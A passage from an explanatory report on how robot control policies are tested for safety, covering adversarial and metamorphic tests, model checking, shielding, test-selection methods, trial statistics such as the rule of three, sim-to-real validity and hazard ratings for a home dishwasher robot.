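If the inputs of two runs have the relation $r_i$, their outputs must have the relation $r_o$. A pair of runs that breaks this rule reveals a fault, even if testers have no oracle to judge either run alone.

In 2022, Eniser and colleagues applied the idea to policies by looking for cases where a policy succeeds at a task but fails at an easier version of it. *Gimitest* repeated this with Cart Pole, making the task easier by starting with the pole closer to upright, and found more than 100 such failures. A tester could do the same in a kitchen. If the robot unloads a full rack safely with the child one metre away, it should also do so with the child two metres away.

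Metamorphic testing also helps with the problem of impossible tests, because if the second situation really is easier, the policy's success in the first is good evidence that the second can be passed. But a robot that hits the child in both situations breaks no metamorphic rule, so the method can't replace an ordinary collision check. Many rules are also too trivial to reveal anything.

In adversarial testing, the tester falsifies what the policy observes. One common technique, the fast gradient sign method, calculates which small change to each number in the observation would do most to move the policy away from its preferred action:

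$$o' = o + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_o L)$$

Here $o$ is the true observation and $\varepsilon$ limits how far each number in it can move. $L$ measures how far the policy's output is from choosing its original action, treating that action as correct. The gradient $\nabla_o L$ shows which way to move each number to increase $L$. The tester needs access to the network's internals to calculate this gradient, but other attacks work without such access.

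*Gimitest* attacked a Mountain Car policy after every action and recorded the states in which the policy's action changed. Most were near the start or where the car was building up speed to leave the valley. Pang and colleagues' steering experiment suggests that a changed action alone is poor evidence of failure, so the tester should also check whether the car still reaches the top.

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that adversarial attacks often create unrealistic states and test robustness rather than whether the policy meets its requirements. *Gimitest* defends these attacks, arguing that carefully designed disturbances and random noise expose the same sensitivity. Both points have merit, and the size of $\varepsilon$ matters. If the robot's depth camera is accurate to two centimetres, a collision caused by a one-centimetre error is a serious warning, while one that requires a 30-centimetre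 error in one exact pattern is mainly relevant to deliberate sabotage.

### Model checking and shielding

Gross and colleagues used model checking in their taxi experiment. This method covers every state the policy can reach, which no number of test runs can do. It requires a formal model that lists the states and the probabilities of moving between them. Because the policy determines the action in each state, a program can then calculate the exact probability of an unwanted event.

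Suppose a robot is holding a wet plate. It has a 90% chance of placing the plate safely and a 10% chance of letting it slip. If the plate slips, the robot has a 50% chance of catching it and trying again, and otherwise the plate breaks. If $x$ is the probability that the plate eventually breaks, then

$$x = 0.1 \times (0.5x + 0.5)$$

which gives $x \approx 0.053$. The robot breaks about one plate in nineteen. A model checker solves the same kind of equation for thousands or millions of states at once. Its oracle is a formal requirement, for example that the probability of a broken plate must stay below 1%.

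*Gimitest* mentions COOL-MC, a tool that combines training and model checking, which lets developers check a policy at any stage of training. But the result is only as accurate as the model. If the real chance of a slip is 20%, the robot will break about one plate in nine, whatever figure the calculation gave. In 2022, Tappler and colleagues reported that formal verification methods could not yet handle neural networks of industrial size.

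Shielding is a way to prevent failures during use. A shield is a program between the policy and the motors. Each time the policy proposes an action, the shield uses a model of the environment to check whether the action could lead to a state from which an accident is unavoidable. If so, it replaces the action with a permitted one. In Tappler and colleagues' terms, the shield stops the policy from moving from a boundary state to a bad state.

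Developers who use a shield need to show that it catches every dangerous action the policy proposes, but they may not need to show that the policy never proposes one. Whether the shield catches them all depends on how well it predicts what will happen. Tappler and colleagues point out that such methods typically need a complete and faithful model of the environment, which developers often don't have. A kitchen robot's shield would have to predict how fast a toddler can turn and grab the robot's arm, whereas a force limit in the motor electronics doesn't depend on any such prediction.

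Testers also have to check how the shield affects the robot's usefulness. A shield that blocks every movement near a person might prevent the robot from washing the dishes. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot water over a child.

### Selecting tests with several policies

In 2025, Betten and colleagues introduced Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), a method for finding tests that stay useful after retraining. It takes candidate tests from any test generator and runs several strong policies on each.

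If $\Pi$ is a set of $m$ policies and the oracle $O$ returns 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the difficulty of test case $x$ is

$$\text{difficulty}(x, \Pi) = \mathbb{I}\big(\exists \pi \in \Pi : O(x, \pi) = 0\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x, \pi_j)$$

The first part, $\mathbb{I}(\dots)$, equals 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 if none does. The second part is the share of policies that fail.

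For example, five versions of the kitchen robot might face a test in which a cup stands on the half-open dishwasher door. If three versions knock the cup off, the difficulty score is $1 \times 3/5 = 0.6$. If four do, it is 0.8, the highest possible score with five policies. If all five do, the share of failures is 1, but the score is 0 because the first part of the formula is 0 when no version has shown that the case can be solved.

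Like the filter that Kang and colleagues used, this rule can hide a weakness that all the policies share. A maker that uses MPTCS to decide on a release should therefore have a person review the rejected cases.

Choosing tests by difficulty alone could produce thousands of slight variations on one problem. To avoid this, MPTCS sorts the candidates into an archive, a grid of cells called niches. One axis measures how much the observations vary when the different policies run the test, which indicates how differently they handle it. The other measures how confident the policies are about their actions at the start. Each niche holds only one test, and only a more difficult candidate can replace it. A test with a difficulty score of 0.8 would replace one with 0.6, but a test with 0.4 can still enter the archive if its niche is empty.

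Betten and colleagues tried the method on four simplified Atari games from the MinAtar collection. They had trained more than 100 policies for each game. They divided strong ones into two groups of similar quality, using 15 policies to select the tests and 20 others only for evaluation. They counted a run as a failure if the policy lost within the first ten steps.

The candidate tests came from MDPFuzz and from a genetic algorithm that altered existing tests over 1,000 rounds. Betten and colleagues compared the tests that MPTCS selected with tests selected because a single policy failed them. The table shows how many percentage points higher the failure rate of the 20 evaluation policies was on the MPTCS tests, and the share of candidates that at least one policy had passed.

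| Game | Increase in failures, genetic algorithm | Increase in failures, MDPFuzz | Confirmed solvable, genetic algorithm | Confirmed solvable, MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23 | 5 | about 90% | 74% |
| Breakout | 15 | 17 | 73% | 63% |
| Seaquest | 14 | 10 | 80% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 6 | 49% | 38% |

In Seaquest, for example, the failure rate with the genetic algorithm rose from 77.4% to 91.7%. The increase was small in Space Invaders because most of the evaluation policies already failed the single-policy tests. The MDPFuzz columns are a better guide to what a developer would gain by filtering existing tests, because the genetic algorithm had used all 15 policies to develop its candidates, which made even its single-policy tests harder than usual.

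Betten and colleagues also varied the number of selecting policies from two to 20. Adding policies made the tests harder, but by less each time. One reason is that the formula caps difficulty at 0.8 with five policies and 0.95 with 20. A developer with only a handful of policies can therefore still benefit, and running five takes a quarter of the computation of running 20.

The niches made the tests more varied in three of the four games. Compared with keeping the 2,500 most difficult tests, they increased the number of different observations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders and by about half in Asterix and Seaquest. In Breakout, the number fell slightly. Without niches, one of the 20 evaluation policies accounted for 91% of passes in Asterix. A developer using those tests might have thought this policy was far better than the others, when it was only good at one kind of problem.

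All the policies for a game came from the same training script, so the experiment doesn't show that the tests would suit policies trained in another way. The ten-step limit also means the tests catch only immediate disasters, so a robot that gradually builds an unstable stack of bowls would pass.

### Tools for developers

MPTCS looks for tests that most policies fail. A company choosing which policy to release needs tests that rank the policies correctly, and a test that almost all of them fail is poor at ranking them. In February 2023, Sony had to choose among hundreds of good policies for GT Sophy, an AI driver it was about to release to players of the racing game Gran Turismo 7.

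Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) explains Morrill and colleagues' selection method as a game between two players. The first player chooses a small set of tests, and the opponent looks for the policy whose score on those tests is furthest from its average score on all the tests. In one example, if the first player chooses the hardest test, the opponent picks a policy that scores −1 on that test but 0.4 on average, an error of 1.4. A test that separates the stronger policies from the weaker ones is a better choice, because the largest error the opponent can then cause is 0.6.

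The full method also lets the opponent change how much each test matters, because the developer may not know this in advance. To keep the opponent from being unrealistically hostile, the method draws $N$ random combinations of policies and priorities and lets the opponent use the worst $k$. If the developer chooses $k = 5$ and $N = 100$, for example, the method guards against roughly the worst 5% of cases.

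In a demonstration, Sony AI raced 46 policies against each other, 20 times per pair. RPOSST then selected two of the 46 as test opponents. Races against these two identified the same three strongest policies as the full results, so future policies would need only one twenty-third as much testing. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is good enough to release. And because RPOSST picks only from the original 46, its tests won't include a reckless opponent unless one of those 46 drove recklessly.

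*Gimitest* is meant to make testing less laborious. Most RL simulators have a "reset" function that starts a new run and a "step" function that carries out one action. Gimitest lets testers run their code before and after each of these functions. Code attached to "reset" can set up a difficult starting situation, and code attached to "step" can distort an observation or check for a collision. A separate component records everything that happens. Gimitest can therefore support search, fuzzing, metamorphic testing and adversarial testing.

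Its developers showed why this is useful with a simulated moon lander. They varied the spacecraft's initial push and looked for crashes using an evolutionary search, a fuzzer and random testing. The first two each found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe after a push downwards and to the right. A tester using only one method would have formed a different picture of the policy's weaknesses.

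*Gimitest*'s developers also had the language model GPT-4 read the Cart Pole simulator's code, identify settings such as gravity and pole length, and write tests that changed them. This worked, but Cart Pole is a very simple simulator. *Gimitest* doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and its developers haven't studied how it works with complex outside simulators such as CARLA, though robot developers would probably need both capabilities.

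### From a video game to a kitchen

Nearly all these methods rely on returning to a chosen state as often as necessary. Tappler and colleagues' algorithm goes back whenever the character dies, and MPTCS runs every policy from the same starting point. In a real kitchen, someone has to put everything back by hand, and no two runs start in exactly the same way. For a boundary state, the tester would also have to recreate the arm's speed at the critical moment, and would have to use a dummy in place of the child.

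These tests also rely on runs that take little time and effort. In Betten and colleagues' experiment, the genetic algorithm created 200 candidates in each of its 1,000 rounds and ran 15 policies on every one, for a total of three million runs for one game. At one minute per run, including the time to put everything back, a single robot would need more than five and a half years to do as many runs. Developers can do much of this work in a simulated kitchen if the simulated plates slip and break like real ones.

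Failure is also clearly defined in a game, since the character dies or the ball is lost. A kitchen robot may finish its task without triggering any alarm but leave a knife pointing upwards in the cutlery basket, where it injures someone who reaches in an hour later. Someone has to anticipate this hazard and write an oracle for it, because a search can only find failures that its oracle is written to detect.

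Some of the ideas need far fewer runs. A maker with five versions of a policy could try each of them once in 40 carefully chosen kitchen scenes. At five minutes per run, this would take about 17 hours. The maker would learn which scenes are solvable and which defeat most versions, and could reuse the hardest scenes after every update. Moving the dummy further away in some of them would add a metamorphic check. However, with one run per version in each scene, the maker couldn't tell a real weakness from bad luck.

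## How many trials are enough, and can simulation supply them?

The number of trials a maker needs depends on what it wants to show. A few hundred runs give a useful estimate of everyday performance, such as how often a robot loads the dishwasher correctly. Showing that serious injuries are rare would take hundreds of thousands or even millions of hours of operation. A simulator can produce that many hours, but they are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated kitchen behaves like a real one.

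### What nine successes in ten show

A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials has an observed success rate of 90%. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would complete in an endless series of similar trials, may be quite different. A 95% confidence interval is a range that a tester calculates from the results, using a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. With the Clopper-Pearson method, the ends of the interval after $k$ successes in $n$ trials are the rates $p_L$ and $p_U$ for which

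$$P(X \ge k \mid p_L) = 0.025 \quad \text{and} \quad P(X \le k \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of successes. For nine in ten, the interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. A robot with a true rate of 56% would do this well about once in 40 sets of ten trials, so the tester can't confidently rule it out.

The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of trials grows and the observed rate stays at 90%. The figures for 70 and 1,030 trials come from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*.

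| Successes | Trials | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| 63 | 70 | 80.5% to 95.9% |
| 90 | 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 927 | 1,030 | 88.0% to 91.8% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many trials. Researchers who work with physical robots can seldom run that many. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) put the usual number at 10 to 60 trials per setting. The number is low because someone has to reset the scene each time and large policies run slowly.

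A single successful run, such as Figure's dishwasher demonstration, is very weak evidence. It rules out only true success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence, and even that holds only if the company didn't pick the run from several attempts.

Long chores also need very reliable steps. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step chore about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$), and a 61-step chore about 54% of the time. To complete 95% of 20-step chores, it must get about 99.74% of steps right. A tester who checked each step separately would need about 1,170 attempts at every step without a failure to support that figure. Testing the whole chore takes far less work, since 59 complete runs without a failure are enough to support a 95% success rate, and it also shows how errors compound.

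### The rule of three

The calculation is simpler for harms that should almost never happen. If each trial has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the probability of $n$ harmless trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Tappler and colleagues' formula for how often to repeat an action is the same equation, solved for $n$ instead of $p$.

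The rule also works with hours in place of trials. A developer who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a robot bruises someone less than once in 100,000 working hours needs about 300,000 hours without a bruise. To claim less than one harm in a million hours, the developer needs about three million hours without harm, which would take a test fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day just over a year. If one person is hurt during testing, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and after a second injury it becomes 6.3.

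Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, has one of the larger published totals of operating time. The company's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* reports more than 65,000 hours, and according to The Robot Report the robots worked those hours under agreements covering nine customer facilities. Neither source gives an injury count. Even if nobody had been seriously harmed, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one serious harm per 21,700 hours. A robot that seriously hurt someone once every 100,000 hours on average would still have about a 52% chance of a clean record after 65,000 hours.

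These hours are also weaker evidence about contact with people than the calculation suggests. Agility Robotics describes Digit 5 as its first humanoid engineered to work close to people without physical barriers, so the total comes from earlier machines. A barrier prevents a robot from hitting a bystander however badly it moves. The total is good evidence that the machines can keep working through a shift in the factories and warehouses where the company is selling Digit, but a home robot's maker could use very little of it.

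### When the hours don't count in full

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the software stays the same and that the test homes resemble the customers' homes, but any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

A hundred runs in one kitchen are not independent, because they share the same floor, lighting and dishwasher. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs in the same kitchen and the tester does $m$ runs in each, then $n$ runs are worth only

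$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 runs spread over ten kitchens and a correlation of just 0.1, the tester has the equivalent of about 92 independent runs. Spread over 100 kitchens, the same 1,000 runs would be worth about 526. Copies of one policy also share its flaws, so adding robots to the same kitchens helps less than adding kitchens.

Software updates limit how many hours of testing each version gets. Suppose a maker runs 100 robots for eight hours a day and updates them every 30 days. Each version then runs for 24,000 hours, which is enough to rule out only rates above one harm in 8,000 hours. The maker may argue that hours from earlier versions still count because the update was small, but it then needs evidence that the update didn't affect safety.

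Volunteers for a home trial may have tidier homes, fewer pets and more patience with robots than the average customer. If a certain injury happens only where a baby crawls on the floor, a trial without babies cannot measure its rate, even after three million hours. Supervision can also hide harm. If an engineer catches a falling pan that might have hurt someone, the hour passes without an injury, so the records should count the rescue.

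### Repeating the same test on one arm

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much results vary on a real robot. The study tested four imitation-learning policies on a robot arm with a few hundred dollars of parts. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket and leave two red balls alone. Cowling trained the policies on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, with several random seeds, and tested each trained model on the same ten ball arrangements. The arm made 1,340 scored attempts in 17 days.

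In twelve cases, Cowling retested the same trained model on the same ten arrangements. The two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. A third of the individual arrangements changed from success to failure or the reverse, almost as many as if each outcome had been an independent draw. Two sets of ten trials have to differ by about six successes, for example 2 against 8, before the difference can be distinguished from chance.

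For some policies, the random seed used in training added to the variation. Four versions of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, were trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds and succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times out of 10. A laboratory that trained only one of them could have reported a success rate as low as 30% or as high as 90%.

With a method called Diffusion Policy, the order of the seeds reversed when the training set grew from 100 demonstrations to 200. With 100, seed 1 scored 6 and seed 3 scored 0, and seed 3 scored 0 again when Cowling repeated the test. With 200, seed 1 scored 3 and seed 3 scored 7, but the same seed 3 model scored 2 six days later. A maker that chose its release candidate from the first test of the 200-demonstration models would probably have mistaken luck for quality. The other two policies showed no clear differences between seeds, although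 Cowling notes that the tests could have detected only large ones.

The number of trials also limited the comparison between policies. With 12 demonstrations, a large pretrained model called $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 16 of 40 attempts and ACT, a smaller model trained from scratch, in one. With 100 demonstrations, ACT succeeded in 37 of 40 and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 30. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time, so even 40 attempts each weren't enough to show which was better.

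Someone also has to record the outcomes correctly. The operator who scored the attempts knew which model was running. Cowling compared the score sheet with the joint and camera recordings and found disagreements in 27 of the 1,340 cases, or 2%. The corrections reduced the total from 473 successes to 463, which barely changes the success rate. But at that error rate, 10,000 runs would contain about 200 wrong entries, enough to hide a single harmful event.

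One arm, one task and one operator are a narrow base for general conclusions. Cowling also tested the policies on different days, under different lighting. Because the policies learned by imitation, the exact amount of variation may not apply to RL. Still, the ball task was about as easy to repeat as a robot test can be. At 50 seconds per attempt, including the reset, all 1,340 attempts add up to less than 19 hours. The same number of four-minute dishwasher runs, with ten minutes to put everything back after each one, would take more than 300 hours.

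### Getting more out of each trial

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) argue that reporting a success rate alone is not enough. They recommend that researchers also describe the test conditions, use several measures of performance, analyse the results statistically and explain how the robot failed. For a dishwasher test, the report would cover the lighting, the types of dishes, the time taken, the force of any contact, the confidence interval and each kind of failure.

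Cowling's results show how useful it can be to describe failures. In 282 attempts the arm never really started to move. Diffusion Policy failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts, apparently because it had learned to copy the few seconds at the beginning of most demonstrations when the human operator kept still. After Cowling cut those seconds and retrained the policy, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts. A tester who recorded only successes and failures might have missed this easy repair.

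For a release decision, the lowest plausible performance matters more than the average. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calculating that lower bound from as few runs as possible. In the simplest case, 18 successes in 20 trials support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least 72%. The method can also bound a whole range of outcomes, so a maker might be able to claim that at least 90% of runs will put away five plates and at least 70% will put away eight. The bound applies only to the environment where the runs took place, so a different kitchen needs its own runs.

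Testers can also save trials by stopping early, but they need a method designed for it. Suppose a tester compares two equally good policies after every ten trials, up to 100, and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold for significance. The chance of declaring a false winner is roughly 19%, because each comparison is another chance for a random difference to pass the threshold. Snyder and colleagues warn that adding trials to an inconclusive test causes the same problem.

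STEP, a 2025 method for comparing robot policies, spreads the permitted risk of error over all the trials the tester might run. The tester sets a maximum number of trials in advance, stops early if one policy is clearly better, and reaches no decision if the policies are too close at the end. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods of this kind.

STEP works with plain successes and failures. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit. They point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves would both have a success rate of zero. Their method, N-SCORE, runs the old and new policies in pairs and gives each run a score between 0 and 1. It keeps a running measure of evidence, $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

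$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big(1 + \xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ is the new policy's score in pair $n$, $r_{0,n}$ is the old policy's score, and $\xi_{n-1}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the result counts. The method can use only earlier results to set $\xi$. If the new policy scores 0.8, the old one scores 0.4 and $\xi$ is 0.5, the result multiplies the evidence by 1.2. Swapping the two scores would multiply it by 0.8 instead.

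The tester declares the new policy better once $X$ reaches 20. If the policy isn't better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore look at the results after every pair without raising the risk of a false winner above 5%. Snyder and colleagues tried N-SCORE on data from more than 4,500 physical runs and 2,000 simulated ones. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential methods that use only success or failure. According to Cowling, a team at the Toyota Research Institute has also applied statistical methods of this type at scale, in a 2025 study of large robot models.

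A maker could adapt the formula to a release decision by replacing the old policy's score with the score it requires. But even with early stopping, proving that a harm is rare takes many runs. Suppose each harmless run scores 1, each harmful run scores 0 and the requirement is no more than one harm in 100,000 runs. Even with $\xi$ at 1, the evidence grows by only a thousandth of a percent per harmless run, so reaching 20 takes about 300,000 harmless runs, which matches the rule of three.

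Measuring near misses gives the tester more information than waiting for injuries. If a robot records the peak force of every contact, 200 runs yield 200 measurements, and a steady rise towards the harmful level is a warning long before anyone is hurt. The tester still can't estimate the rate of severe blows from ordinary bumps, because the two can have different causes, such as a slightly misjudged reach for a bump and a failed joint sensor for a severe blow.

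### Whether a simulator matches reality

Computing power is not the main obstacle to simulating three million hours. Running in real time, the 200,000 parallel environments that Figure used for its balance controller would simulate three million hours in 15 hours. Simulating cameras, dishes and people takes far more computation, but a large company could still simulate an enormous number of hours. The rule of three would then give a precise limit on how often the robot causes harm in the simulator.

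To find out whether a simulator is realistic, researchers can run the same set of policies in both places and compare the success rates. A common measure is the correlation coefficient

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(q_i - \bar{q})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (q_i - \bar{q})^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is policy $i$'s success rate in simulation, $q_i$ is its real success rate, and the bars denote averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

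A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is useful for choosing between policies, but it doesn't show that the simulated rates are right. Suppose five policies succeed 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time in real kitchens, and 80%, 84%, 88%, 92% and 96% of the time in simulation. The correlation is 1, although the policy that fails half the time in real kitchens fails only one time in five in simulation. Before a maker relies on simulated rates for a release, it should also check how far they are from the real ones.

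The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. If some barely work and others are excellent, almost any simulator will tell them apart and achieve a high correlation. A maker usually has to choose between several good policies, for which a high correlation is harder to achieve. Noise in the real trials also lowers the correlation. If each real success rate comes from ten attempts, and the number of successes could change by two on a repeat, even a perfect simulator won't correlate perfectly with the real results.

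A stricter check is whether a change in conditions has the same effect in simulation as in reality. Cowling found that under brighter light, one version of Diffusion Policy started moving in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2, but the light made little difference to SmolVLA, which started in 36 instead of 32. A simulator that reproduced both results would deserve more trust than one that only ranked the two policies correctly. Cowling plans to test a simulated copy of the arm in a later study.

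In March 2026, Snyder and colleagues called simulation an imperfect substitute for physical trials and wrote that the gap between them makes rigorous comparison difficult. NVIDIA, which develops simulation software for robots, criticises most existing simulated tests. Developers often train and test a policy in the same simulated scenes, so a high score may only mean that the policy has memorised them. Simulated images also still look different from real ones. Developers can instead reconstruct a real room from photographs, but this can take more than an hour per scene.

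NVIDIA's RoboLab is a simulation platform with an initial set of 120 tabletop tasks, and users can add new ones within minutes. No policy its researchers tried could perform more than four complex subtasks in one task, and vague instructions consistently led to failures. These results are useful warnings for home robots, since a family will say "clear this up" more often than it lists each plate. But NVIDIA's post gives no figure for how closely policies' scores in RoboLab match their scores on real robots.

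NVIDIA also uses simulation to find out which conditions cause trouble. The tester varies many conditions at once, then estimates which ones are most strongly associated with failure:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the conditions and $x$ for the outcome. If the light is dim in 20% of all runs but in 50% of the failures, the robot fails 2.5 times as often in dim light as it does on average. Because the tester sets the light at random, this is good evidence that dim light causes the extra failures. In real homes, dim light may coincide with evenings, crowded kitchens and tired children, so the same pattern would be harder to interpret.

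### Contact, cloth and people

Simulators predict the motion of a robot arm through empty air quite well, because it depends on a few lengths, masses and motor forces. Contact is much harder to predict. A millimetre can determine whether a plate drops into its slot or catches on the wire, and whether it slips depends on water, soap and the wear of the rubber on the fingers. Cowling put silicone tape on the gripper for friction and replaced the felt balls as they wore out. A simulator would have to model such details in every kitchen, where nobody replaces the worn objects.

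Cloth is also difficult to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a plate, but a towel can fold at any point, so a simulator has to divide it into a mesh of hundreds or thousands of points and calculate how they pull on each other and what happens when layers touch. Small errors in the stiffness or friction values can make the simulated towel land in a heap instead of a neat fold.

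People are the hardest to simulate because they react to the robot. A simulated child follows rules written by programmers or learned from recordings, while a real child might be afraid of the robot on the first day and try to ride it by the second week. If the rules never make the simulated child grab the robot's moving arm, even a million simulated encounters won't include it.

Some researchers are trying to avoid hand-written physics by running the policy inside a learned world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras will see after each action. Snyder and colleagues consider this promising but warn that it, too, can differ from reality. A world model trained mostly on successful grasps may predict that the next grasp will succeed even when the policy has aimed badly. DreamTest avoided part of this problem because an ordinary simulator decided the outcome, but for a robot in a home,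 only a physical trial can do that.

### Using simulation for rare events

Simulation is most valuable for dangerous situations that a tester can't stage with a real child. The search methods for RL policies find such situations but don't show how often they lead to harm. To estimate the rate, the tester can simulate the dangerous condition far more often than it occurs and then correct for this:

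$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{harm} \mid c)$$

where each $c$ is a condition and no two conditions overlap. For example, suppose a child runs towards the moving arm in one dishwasher run out of 10,000, and the arm hits the child in 1% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would produce one collision in a million runs. If the tester makes the child run towards the arm every time, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 collisions, and multiplying the 1% by one in 10,000 gives the same answer.

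This method reduces the number of trials needed only if both numbers are known. The 1% comes from the simulator and is only as accurate as its model of the child and the brakes. The one in 10,000 has to come from observing families, and if the true figure is one in 500, the harm will be 20 times as frequent as calculated. The calculation also leaves out any dangerous condition that nobody thought to include.

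Snyder and colleagues mention recent methods that combine a small number of physical trials with a large number of simulated ones. In a simple version, the tester recreates each physical trial in the simulator, finds the average difference between the real and simulated outcomes, and adds it to the average of all the simulated runs:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - s_i)$$

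Here $N$ is the large number of simulated runs, $n$ is the number of matched pairs, and each $s$ or $q$ is now a single outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the simulator overestimates the success rate, the second part of the formula corrects for it.

Combining simulation with physical trials can add surprisingly little precision. Suppose a robot succeeds 80% of the time and a tester runs 50 physical trials. If the simulator correctly predicts 90% of the outcomes, and wrongly predicts success as often as it wrongly predicts failure, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 80 physical trials. At 84% accuracy the gain disappears, and below that this simple method is less precise than the physical trials alone.

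### Testing in real buildings

Field tests include conditions that nobody thought to put in the simulator or the laboratory. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger interviewed three developers and analysed the records of a ten-month campaign with a disinfection robot. The robot, made by the start-up Kelo, drives through buildings and disinfects surfaces with ultraviolet lamps. The light is dangerous to people, so the robot switches the lamps off when its cameras detect someone nearby.

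The developers held informal sessions two or three times a week in which one of them tried to make the robot fail. Ortega and colleagues report that these sessions exposed defects caused by varied real surroundings and helped identify unusual cases that the formal risk assessment could have missed. The developers then added relevant cases to longer, planned tests, in which they ran the robot all day for a week. They ended up testing more situations than their written test procedures contained.

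The planned tests concentrated on the limits of the robot's sensors. The developers listed distances from zero to ten metres and marked where each sensor arrangement would certainly detect a person, where it would certainly fail and where they weren't sure. They did most of their testing in the uncertain range and at its edges. A home robot's maker could use the same method to test whether the robot detects a child half hidden by a dishwasher door.

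The campaign also found faults that a test of the policy alone would miss. Most of the 16 formal incident reports concerned hardware, while the reports on individual runs mainly described software failures. The faults included failures of wheels, communication and the robot's estimate of its own position. They illustrate the value of field testing, but Ortega and colleagues don't count how many of them a laboratory would have caught.

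Even in this campaign, the written tests of person detection covered few conditions. They all used natural light, the same room and one person, who usually stood or sat still, and the procedures allowed a poster in place of a real person. The developers had an in-house tool for linking each run to its failures but used it only occasionally because entering the data took too long. As a result, many log files have no matching report. A maker needs complete records to apply the rule of three, because an hour counts as failure-free only if someone can show that nothing went wrong in it.

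## What harm can a home robot do, and how is each hazard tested?

Testers record only the harms they have thought to look for, so the maker of a home robot needs a hazard analysis before any trial. In it, the maker lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, rates each one, reduces the worst and tests what remains.

### Rating the hazards of the dishwasher chore

The hazard list has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as correct use. A child may hang from the robot's arm, or a parent may hand it a carving knife against the manual's instructions. Engineers then rate each hazard for severity (how bad the injury would be), exposure (how often people are in that situation) and avoidability (whether they could get out of the way).

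The table gives illustrative hazard ratings for a prototype dishwasher robot that has no protections yet. Severity and exposure run from 1 to 4. Avoidability runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means the person can do almost nothing to avoid the harm.

| Hazard | Severity × exposure × avoidability | How to reduce it | How to test what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot falls on a child | 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 | Lower the mass, improve balance | Push the robot from every side, next to a child-sized dummy with sensors |
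| Robot drops a knife | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 | Refuse sharp objects, or carry them low | Bump the arm while it holds a blunt copy |
| Hot water spills | 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 | Wait until the load cools | Interrupt the robot while it carries cold, coloured water, and measure the splash |
| Joint pinches a finger | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | Cover the gaps, limit the force | Put a finger-sized force sensor in each gap |
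| Robot blocks the exit in a fire | 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 | Keep it out of doorways | Cut the battery in a doorway and time how long an adult takes to move the robot |

The fall ranks as the most urgent hazard. But multiplying the ratings is crude, because they are rankings, not measurements. The blocked exit has the lowest score, although it could kill a whole family. A careful maker would review every hazard with a severity of 4, whatever its total score.

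Engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design. If they can't, they add a protective device, and they rely on warnings only as a last resort. They then rate the hazard again and look for new ones, because a protection such as an automatic stop can create them.

Restricting what the robot does is often the easiest design change. In a 2021 project, Carnegie Mellon University students addressed the hazard of harmful autonomous actions by allowing only a few specific actions, with collision detection and several emergency stops. The maker of a general-purpose home robot gives up much of the protection that restricting actions provides, because customers buy the robot to do a variety of chores.

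### Softening a blow

A simple model shows which design choices matter when an arm hits someone. It treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, and the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}$$

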